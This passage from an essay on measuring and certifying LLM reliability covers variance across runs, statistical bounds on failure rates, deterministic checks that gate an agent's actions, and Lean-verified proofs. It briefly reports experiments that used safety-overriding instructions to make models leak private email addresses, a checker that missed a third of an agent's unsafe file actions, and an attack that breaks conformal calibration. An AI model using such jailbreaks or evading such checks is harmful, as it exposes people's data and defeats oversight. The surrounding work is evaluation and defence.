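Setting the temperature to zero did not stop runs from diverging. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, but then one planned to search for a piece of code and the other to check the source files. The first eventually put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. On one scaffold, temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. The three models tested are no longer current, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

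Agents' results on individual tasks can vary much more than their overall scores, as with the diffusion language models. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same test of the model GLM-5.1 five times, and the quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

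Error bars based only on the spread between runs leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) criticises a leading agent benchmark for this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In the results from Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 problems were a random sample, the standard error of a single run for new problems would be $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points. About half of that variance would come from the choice of problems, so averaging ten runs would only reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points.

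### Choosing the number of runs

The right number of runs depends on the cost of a new question compared with that of another run. Suppose each question costs $c_q$ to write and check, and each run costs $c_r$, including grading. A test with $N$ questions and $K$ runs of each costs $N(c_q + Kc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when the tester minimises

$$\left(B + \frac{W}{K}\right)(c_q + Kc_r).$$

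Only two terms in the expanded product depend on $K$: $Bc_rK$, which grows with it, and $Wc_q/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{c_q}{c_r}}.$$

In the worked example, $W/B$ is 3. If an expert charges $50 to write and check a question and a run costs 50 cents, the best number of runs per question is about 17. If a run costs as much as a question, the best number is about two. When a doctor has to grade every output, most of the cost of a run is the doctor's time, so the budget is usually better spent on new cases than on repeat runs.

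A small pilot gives the values of $B$ and $W$. The tester runs every question twice and counts the questions on which one run succeeds and the other fails. The two runs disagree on a question with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $W$ is half the share of questions on which they disagree. In the example, the runs would disagree on about 24% of questions, which gives $W = 0.12$. Subtracting $W$ from the total variance, $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, leaves $B = 0.04$.

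Giving extra runs only to the questions on which the first two runs disagreed saves money, but it distorts the score if the other questions are scored on their first two runs alone. A model with an 80% chance of success on every question would succeed twice on 64% of them, and each of these would be scored as 100%. The 32% with mixed results would average about 80% after many more runs, and the remaining 4% would be scored as zero. The reported average would be nearly 90% instead of 80%.

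To compare two models, Wang recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This removes much of the between-question variance because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester analysed their scores separately. Pairing the questions reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that variance in the difference between two models usually came more from repeated runs on the same question than from differences between questions, so extra runs are often more useful for comparing models than for measuring one.

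If the aim is only to compare two agents on a fixed benchmark, the number of complete runs each agent needs is roughly

$$K = 2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. At a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36. A single task can require even more. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents worked on one task, and detecting the effect of a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version. Telling different agents apart took between 39 and 113.

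### The objection of cost

The main objection to this approach is that it requires a lot of computing. Detecting a one-point difference between two agents on SWE-Bench-Verified would take 36,000 attempts in total, or about 15 billion tokens at the average attempt length in the study. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem for groups with little computing power. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) looks for the smallest number of repetitions that gives reliable conclusions, and runs each model three times on a set of mathematics problems.

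The objection applies most strongly to detecting tiny differences, which few buyers need to do. A hospital choosing between two scribes can treat a one-point difference as a tie and decide on price. A developer who has already run a test once can pair the questions without more runs. In the worked example, running every question three times would reduce the standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points, more than half of the largest reduction that repeated runs could achieve.

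Reliability on one particular task is harder to check with few runs. A model with a true success rate of 86% on a task will still succeed in all of 20 runs about 5% of the time. A company that needs a failure rate below one in a thousand would have to run the task thousands of times or find another kind of evidence.

### Decisions that an average cannot support

An average with a proper error bar is enough to predict a workload. If a model succeeds on 80% of requests in testing, a company that gives it 10,000 similar requests should expect about 2,000 failures and can hire staff to deal with them. But the company can't work out from the average which requests it can leave to the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. With enough runs, a company could automate the tasks in the first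 group and have people handle the rest.

An average can also rise while the model gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average on 104 bank-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Chance probably explains some of those falls. By an approximate test, 46 of the changes, up or down, were statistically significant, though about five would be expected to pass by chance alone. A bank that already relied on the model for one of the affected tasks would need to check its performance on that task before installing the new version.

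More runs also do not help with a mistake the model makes every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On one type of decision, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts, and the best agent got about 11% of tasks right every time. Repeating these tasks gives stronger evidence of the failure, but only a change to the system can fix it.

A success rate gives every failure the same weight. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 43% of the failed runs left an unintended change in the records, and 25% lacked a change that the task required. An agent scores zero whether it fails to close a ticket or gives an employee access to customer data. A company that wants to limit unauthorised changes therefore has to count them separately and set a separate acceptance criterion for them. If it needs a guaranteed upper limit on their rate, an estimate with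 a standard error is not enough.

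## The view that failure rates can be bounded by certificates

A company that must keep unauthorised changes below a certain rate needs an upper limit on that rate. Supporters of statistical certificates want an evaluation to end with such a limit and an exact description of the requests it covers. A certificate here is a mathematical bound that anyone can compute. Unlike a medical device certificate, it doesn't need approval from a competent body.

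### From a count of failures to a bound

The tester first writes a specification, which for an AI scribe might require the note to list every allergy the patient mentioned and no others. The tester then defines a probability distribution over prompts, such as the uniform distribution over all consultations a hospital recorded in May, and draws prompts from it independently. The system runs once on each prompt, and a judge counts the failures.

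Suppose 10 notes out of 500 fail, an estimated rate of 2%. The exact interval used for IDx-DR is named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. Its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{i=10}^{500}\binom{500}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{500-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{500}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{500-i}=0.025,$$

which gives 0.96% and 3.65%. If the true failure rate were above 3.65%, a test would produce 10 or fewer failures less than 2.5% of the time. The scribe would therefore meet an acceptance criterion of "below 4%" but not one of "below 3%", although the estimate is below both. The approximate method, with 1.96 standard errors on either side, would put the upper end at 3.2%. That is too low, because the binomial distribution is lopsided when failures are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

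One run per prompt is enough for this purpose, even if the scribe's outputs vary. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the scribe fails on consultation $x$. If the tester draws a consultation at random and runs the scribe once, the chance of a failure is the average of $q(x)$ over all consultations, which is the overall failure rate. This chance is the same for every draw, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The interval therefore accounts for chance in both the choice of consultations and the sampling of tokens.

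One run per consultation, like one run per patient in a medical trial, cannot show how reliable the scribe is on any single consultation. If the scribe fails on a consultation 60% of the time, it still has a 40% chance of passing the only run.

### Prompt distributions written as programs

The hospital has a list of consultations to draw from, but a tester who wants to know how a chatbot handles several hostile questions in a row has to generate the prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes stand for things or questions and whose edges connect related ones. One program uses PrimeKG, a medical database with about four million relations. It picks a drug at random, then a disease the drug treats and a disease in which the drug is dangerous, and asks the model which drug treats the first but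 is dangerous in the second.

Another program certifies conversations using a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program follows the edges through three questions and puts each to the chatbot in turn, with the earlier replies included. Each conversation counts as one trial, which fails if any of the three replies is unsafe. The binomial calculation still works because separate conversations are independent, even though the replies within each one are not.

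For the trials to be independent and alike, the outside tools that a program calls must keep no memory between trials and must behave the same way throughout. A judge that reuses stored verdicts would break this rule, as would a supplier that updates the model halfway through the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that answer questions about images. A driving simulator produced 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

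| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? (always yes) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? (always yes) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? (yes if there is a barrier) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? (yes if there is a barrier) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? (always no) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58–73% | 48–63% |
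| Does a building block the route? (always no) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in the rain is the most striking, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as a critical safety risk. But in the example they show, the model advised against turning because of poor visibility, which they concede was overcautious. LLaVA made a more dangerous mistake when it said the road was clear although a barrier stood in front of the car. The score for stopping counts such mistakes together with unnecessary stops, so it is not a crash rate. The method allows for outputs that vary from run to run, but these results hardly tested that, because the models always chose the most likely token and nearly all the variation came from the scenes.

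There are signs of industry interest. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a technical report on Amazon's Nova 2 models as an example of a company using statistical certification, though a research centre that Amazon runs with the University of Illinois helped fund Lumos.

### Bounding every answer to one prompt

A program can also certify a model's behaviour on one prompt without sampling any answers. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does this by adding up probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities along a partial answer gives the total probability of all the answers that begin that way.

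In a small made-up example, a user asks for a command to list all the files in a folder. The rule forbids any answer containing "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the name of the system's password file. After five calls to the model, BEAVER has sorted the possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "ls -la" | 30% | Obeys the rule |
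| "ls" | 18% | Obeys the rule |
| "echo ~" | 10% | Obeys the rule |
| Anything that starts with "rm" | 12% | Breaks the rule |
| Anything that starts with "chmod" | 5% | Breaks the rule |
| Everything else | 25% | Unresolved |

The chance of a violation is between 17% and 42%, where the upper bound assumes that every unresolved answer breaks the rule. These bounds have no confidence level because the method does no sampling. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text and, if it is unfinished, queries the model for the next tokens, so the gap between the bounds can only shrink. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text at a time can get all the unfinished texts below a given probability with fewer calls to the model.

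A program must be able to check the rule and give the same verdict every time for the same text. The first version of BEAVER, from December 2025, also required that no later text could undo a violation. "Never write rm" meets this condition, but "Write a valid date" does not, since "2024" is an incomplete date that later text can complete. The later version accepts any rule that a program can check on a finished answer, and uses early checks only to save time. For a rule against toxic language, Suresh and colleagues defined "toxic" by a fixed classifier's score.

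The computation required depends on how many different answers are likely. In tests on five models, BEAVER needed an average of 19 calls per prompt when the answer was an email address of up to 16 tokens, and about 1,140 when it was program code of up to 32 tokens. With many prompts running in parallel on one or two high-end processors, the code test took about five seconds per prompt. A tenfold reduction in the probability at which BEAVER stops exploring multiplied the number of calls by five to seven. Even with about 6,100 calls per prompt, 99 of 300 code prompts remained undecided for one model, Qwen3-4B.

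Long answers are a much bigger problem. If the likeliest token always had a probability of 86.7%, as in the earlier example at the lower temperature, the likeliest 32-token text would have a probability of about 1%, and the likeliest 200-token text about four in ten trillion. Real text is more predictable, but a clinical note still has far too many acceptable wordings for BEAVER to add up their probabilities. Suresh and colleagues found the same problem even with short answers. In 301 tests, the written reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways. The method also needs the probabilities of all the likely next tokens, which a company that rents a model usually cannot get.

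To cover more than one prompt, Suresh and colleagues return to sampling. They draw 300 prompts, call a prompt "risky" if BEAVER proves that the chance of a violation is at least 10%, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-4B writing code, 103 of the 300 were risky, which gives an interval of 29% to 40%. The upper end limits only the share that BEAVER can prove risky. Another 143 prompts were undecided, and a buyer who wants an upper limit on the risk would have to count those too, which raises the share in the sample to 82%.

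Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two tools differently, by averaging BEAVER's bounds over the prompts. They asked models for private email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of the collapsed energy company's emails, and added random instructions designed to overcome the models' safety training. Each prompt gives a probability rather than a pass or fail, so they used the empirical Bernstein bound, which sets the margin of error from the spread of the values. Averaged over ten test addresses, the chance that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters kept the address private was between 52% and 76%, so it leaked at least 24% of the time.

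When the same researchers instead sampled one answer per prompt, the interval for keeping the address private was 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to the fact that the sampled answers used the model's default settings, whereas BEAVER covers everything the model could write. An output that is fairly likely under the model's raw probabilities can become rare when the software favours the most likely tokens. A certificate computed at one temperature therefore cannot support a claim about a product that runs at another.

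### Proofs about classifiers

Researchers had already developed proofs without sampling for image classifiers, in work on certified robustness. Such a proof takes one input and shows that the classifier's label stays the same for every input within a set distance of it. For example, a classifier might compute a score from two pixels, $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, and output "crack" if the score is at least zero. An image with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ scores 0.8. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest score the attacker can reach is

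$$0.8 - (3+2)\,\varepsilon.$$

This is at least zero when $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.16, so the label cannot change within that distance. In a real network, the verifier computes the range of possible values layer by layer. These ranges are often wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to prove that a label is constant even when it is.

A proof of this kind is stronger than a sample because it covers every altered image within the distance, including the one an attacker would choose. It would establish whether small changes to the pixels can reverse a result, which the IDx-DR trial did not settle. But it does not show that the original label was correct, and a photograph from a new camera will usually differ from the original by much more than the distance in the proof.

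Chaudhary and colleagues argue that these methods do not work for today's large language models because the calculations are too big, the computed ranges become too wide to be useful, and the verifier needs access to the model's weights. Distance is also less meaningful for text, since a polite rewording may change every token while adding the single word "not" reverses the meaning. BEAVER avoids this problem by covering many possible outputs for one exact input, so its bound no longer applies if the user rephrases the request.

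### Deleting doubtful claims

Certificates can also cover a system that edits a model's answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting the least reliable claims from an answer until there is a stated chance, such as 90%, that everything left is correct. They count a claim as correct if it follows from the reference text treated as true, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains.

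A program splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring function rates how reliable each one seems. Suppose an answer contains two correct claims, scored 0.95 and 0.70, and two wrong ones, scored 0.80 and 0.40. Keeping only the claims that score above 0.80 removes both errors, along with the correct claim scored 0.70. No lower threshold would remove both errors, so this answer's threshold is 0.80.

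With 99 calibration answers whose errors are known, for example, the developer finds the threshold each answer needs for the filter to remove every wrong claim, sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th for all future answers. The threshold a new answer needs is unknown, but if the answer is like the calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case the filter removes every wrong claim. In general, with $n$ calibration answers and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the developer uses the threshold at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

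The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Dobriban applies the same argument to a model that declines to answer when a risk score is too high, and notes that the calibration prompts must represent future users. The guarantee allows for varying outputs because the calibration answers come from the same random process as future ones.

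The 90% is an average over questions. If four-fifths of the questions are about common diseases, a filter could reach that average by being right 95% of the time on those and only 70% of the time on rare diseases. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the exact rate for each kind of case without making assumptions about the data.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models reference material and tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. The guarantee failed when the test questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distractors, and they conclude that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. When they required high factuality, the filter also left many answers empty, which count as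 successes under the usual measure because they contain no errors. This would be a serious flaw in a clinical note, because a filter that deletes a doubtful allergy replaces a possible error with an omission, which is harder for a doctor to notice.

The calibration can become invalid even if users' questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack on systems in which models see one another's answers. A model that changes its answer to agree with the others produces scores that differ from those in the calibration data. Giving some calibration cases more weight can sometimes correct for a new mix of questions, but it does not help here because the questions have not changed.

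### The choice of prompts and rule

The main objection to certificates is that they hold only for the distribution and the specification that the tester chose. For example, the 4,096 possible prompts in the code test by Suresh and colleagues combine 32 fragments of code with instructions meant to provoke insecure code. The interval of 29% to 40% is valid for that collection, but it does not estimate the failure rate for ordinary programmers, and it may not apply to similar attacks on other code. If the result depends mainly on the fragment, a test with 32 fragments has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, roughly three times the margin in the reported interval.

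The specification can also be too narrow. An AI scribe could have a very low certified rate of allergy errors and still record the wrong drug. The result also depends on the judge, because any misjudged output is wrongly counted as a failure or a success.

Chaudhary and colleagues accept that the results depend on the judge's accuracy, but they treat improving judges as a separate research problem and let users switch to better ones as they appear. On distributions, they reply that the assumptions in a Lumos program are explicit, in a form that policymakers as well as engineers can check, and that a tester can change the distribution by editing a few lines. They also argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, so a bound on the failure rate is the strongest guarantee developers can realistically get.

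This is a good answer to anyone who prefers ordinary benchmarks, which also depend on a choice of questions but rarely state what population those questions represent. It does not, however, show that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Developers can best make that plausible by drawing the prompts at random from real use, as in the hospital example, and by fixing the distribution, specification and acceptance criterion before the test. A developer who tries several distributions and publishes the most favourable result can no longer claim 95% confidence.

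A modest change in use doesn't make a certificate worthless. Suppose the hospital opens a new clinic that accounts for 5% of consultations, while the other 95% still follow the tested distribution. Even if the scribe failed on every consultation at the new clinic, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would rise only from 3.65% to

$$0.95 \times 3.65\% + 5\% \approx 8.5\%.$$

The hospital could lower this limit again by testing the scribe on consultations from the new clinic.

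A certified average failure rate offers much less protection against attackers, who can choose their prompts and keep trying. If a chatbot fails on 2% of prompts, an attacker who tries 100 random prompts has an 87% chance of causing at least one failure, and can then reuse the prompt that worked.

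## The view that deterministic checks around the model should carry the guarantee

Supporters of this view leave the language model uncertified and certify the software that decides which of its outputs take effect. That software is ordinary and deterministic, so established testing methods apply to it. The model proposes an action, and a small, checked program permits or blocks it, so an attacker who finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave can do little harm. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calls the line between the model and this program a trust boundary.

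### Three ways to limit what a model can do

The simplest design restricts the model's output to a fixed format. Before the software draws each token, it removes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest to total 100%. In the earlier example, the probabilities for the word after "The scan looks" were 66.5% for "normal", 24.5% for "unclear" and 9.0% for "abnormal". If the format allows only "normal" and "abnormal", their probabilities become 88.1% and 11.9%. The output fits the format at any temperature, but it can still be wrong. The restriction can also hide uncertainty, because most of the runs that would have ended in "unclear" now end in "normal". A well-designed format therefore includes an option such as "cannot tell".

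Another design uses the model only to collect data. A patient tells a chatbot that their blood sugar is 118, the chatbot enters the number in a form, and the patient confirms it. Conventional code then calculates the dose using a formula the model can't change, although the model can still misinterpret the patient's message.

Developers can also let the model produce a complete answer and accept it only if it passes a check. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking the answer 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

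### An insulin app with a fixed dosing rule

UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, separates conversation from dosing. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The main public records are the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and its clearance letter (FDA, 2025), which comes with a summary by the company.

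A healthcare provider first sets up the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do if blood glucose is too low or too high. The patient types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A connected meter can also send readings. The cloud software, which consists of a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service, computes the next dose from the patient's data and the provider's plan.

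By default, the software also caps each adjustment at 20% in either direction. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the provider. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. The claim that the software uses one comes from UpDoc's press release of 25 June (UpDoc, 2026), which announced the clearance of the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models".

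| | FDA documents, December 2025 | Company announcement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Voice and chat interfaces, and software that computes doses from the provider's plan | Language models that talk to patients, and AI agents |
| Use | Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes | Adjusting medications, facilitating lab orders, coordinating with care teams |
| Evidence | Software documentation and usability studies, with no clinical testing | A clinical trial led by the founders at Stanford |

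Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) warned that the company's announcement might refer to a newer clearance than the December one, still unpublished by the FDA. Two law firms have since linked the announcement to the December clearance, McGuireWoods in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. They are probably right, but the public record still doesn't identify the model, its version or its temperature.

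The FDA's decision summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable", but the software was still tested. The company supplied requirements, test protocols, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents, at the level of detail the FDA expects when a fault could seriously affect patients. It also ran usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

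This evidence suits the dosing code well, because a tester can work out the correct dose for any set of inputs and compare it with the app's. It is much weaker for the conversation. Neither document reports how often the app records a different number from the one the patient said, which is the figure most comparable to IDx-DR's sensitivity.

The Stanford trial doesn't fill this gap because it tested an earlier research system, as Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, confirmed in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) notes that the founders started the company three months after the trial ended. After two months, 81% of the earlier system's users had their blood sugar under control, compared with about 25% of patients who received standard care. The users had received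 five times as many prescription adjustments, which Vakili considers the likely reason. The trial is therefore evidence for frequent adjustment under a doctor's plan, but not for the accuracy of the current language model.

The FDA also approved a change control plan that allows the company to make these changes without a new application: revise default values, add insulin products, add dosing features, alter the interface, and add ways to enter data. (The decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists only these five.) Each modified version must pass all its automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

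Replacing the language model is not one of the listed changes, so the company would have to assess whether it needs a new application. But a permitted change could also affect the conversation. For example, the plan allows the company to add Mandarin to the app. If patients then speak Mandarin to the agent, any accuracy measured in English may no longer apply.

### Proofs that no person has read in full

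In autumn 2026, this approach had its clearest success in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument, and that a prose draft exceeded 250,000 pages.

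Even so, it took volunteers only a day to establish that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for full confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
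- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, some by outside programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of these reasons depends on how reliable Claude is. Another run might have produced a different proof or none, but that would not affect this one.

A checker can also have faults. According to Anthropic, Claude had earlier written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, which passed two external checkers. Soon afterwards, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Such bugs are a good reason to use several independently written checkers,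 which are unlikely to share the same bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

Lean can accept a proof even when the formal statement doesn't mean what the mathematician intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd. Someone careless or dishonest might formalize the claim by assuming that $p$ is prime and that $p = 4$, and concluding that $p$ is odd. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the formal statement is true whether or not primes above 2 are odd. Lean accepts the proof because it matches that statement.

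A milder version of the problem is common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains which tests readers should run before they trust such code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the post estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

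Experts can read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis closely because it is short and uses definitions that many people have examined since the nineteenth century. A specification for an AI scribe would be much longer and would not have had that scrutiny.

### The error rate after checking

Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. Let $e$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and $r$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

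$$\frac{em}{em+(1-e)(1-r)}.$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%, and the checker misses 10% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct outputs. Of the 50 wrong outputs, the checker accepts 5. Of the 950 correct ones, it accepts 931. The error rate among accepted outputs is 5/936, or about 0.5%, a tenth of the original rate. The checker also rejects 64 outputs, 19 of them correct, and someone has to handle all 64.

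If $m$ is zero, the result is zero however often the generator fails, as long as it sometimes succeeds. This is why a model that fails at 999 proofs out of 1,000 can still be very useful with Lean. If the checker accepted even one in every 1,000 wrong proofs, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

The formula only works if $m$ is the miss rate for this generator's errors. A checker that catches 90% of errors in a standard test may do much worse if it fails on the same cases as the generator. Suppose one speech model transcribes a patient's call and another checks the transcript against the recording. If most of the errors come from calls with loud background noise, the checker will also do badly on those calls.

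| Share of the generator's errors that the checker misses | Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 | Correct outputs accepted, per 1,000 | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 931 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 931 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 50 | 931 | 5.1% |

In the last row, the check slightly raises the error rate because it rejects only correct outputs. A check that uses different information, such as the readings stored in the patient's glucose meter, is less likely to fail on the same cases as the model.

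The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the 5% error rate comes from 5% of patients for whom the model's output is wrong every time, and each wrong output has a 10% chance of passing the checker. If rejected outputs go to a nurse, about 0.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the system instead reruns the model until the checker accepts an output, every patient in that 5% will eventually receive a wrong output, and the error rate will return to 5%. Unlimited retries are safe with Lean because its miss rate is close to zero.

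### Certificates for pipelines and applications

Koomullil proposes certificates for systems in which a language model is one of several components. One certificate deals with answers that contradict their own sources. For example, the documents a medical tool retrieves may support most of its recommendation, but one of them, the drug label, may rule out the drug for a patient with poor kidney function. Koomullil's system splits an answer into claims and uses a model to judge whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. Code verified in Lean then blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight.

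In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, this system caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler method based on text similarity had a false-block rate of 26.6% when set to catch them all. The result is promising but may overstate the system's performance, because Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds of the test.

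In another test, an AI agent proposed changes to computer files. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden commands. It blocked no legitimate deletions. Its rules did not cover the remaining attacks, although the log could be used to identify which rules needed extending. The 33% miss rate is far higher than Lean's, even though Lean verified the rules in this system too.

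Koomullil explains the limit by distinguishing computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated rule, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is true. The certificates provide only computational verification. A model still judges whether a document contradicts a claim. If the documents contain the same error as the answer, the system will not detect it.

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) adapts conventional certification to unpredictable outputs. A certification authority describes a set of acceptable behaviours and attaches checks to each one, and an accredited laboratory runs the checks. Suppose a model has to write a configuration file that keeps an online service available. If the file sets up several copies of the service, the laboratory checks that traffic can reach them.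 If it uses a load balancer that adds copies automatically, the laboratory checks that the file limits their number. Either solution can pass, so the model's outputs may vary from run to run.

The scheme covers training, adaptation to the task, use of the model and the finished output. But if the supplier keeps the training secret, the laboratory either relies on whatever documents are available or leaves training out. Two certificates under the scheme could therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

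Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on a model that recommends security checks for cloud systems. They gave it the same list of options in two orders and measured the share of its recommendations that changed. With DeepSeek-R1 70B and lists of 50 to 100 options, the average was 85%, compared with about 88% for choosing at random. The test is a little harsh, because every option was suitable for cloud systems and many selections may have been equally good. But it shows that a fixed format guarantees little, since an almost arbitrary selection can be well formed.

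The scheme awards a certificate if the measured share is below a maximum set in advance, but Bena and colleagues don't recommend a value for that maximum. Their example certificate records a share of 64% for a Mistral model. A buyer would need to read the recorded share, because having a certificate is little evidence of whether the order of the list still matters.

### Wrong data in correct code

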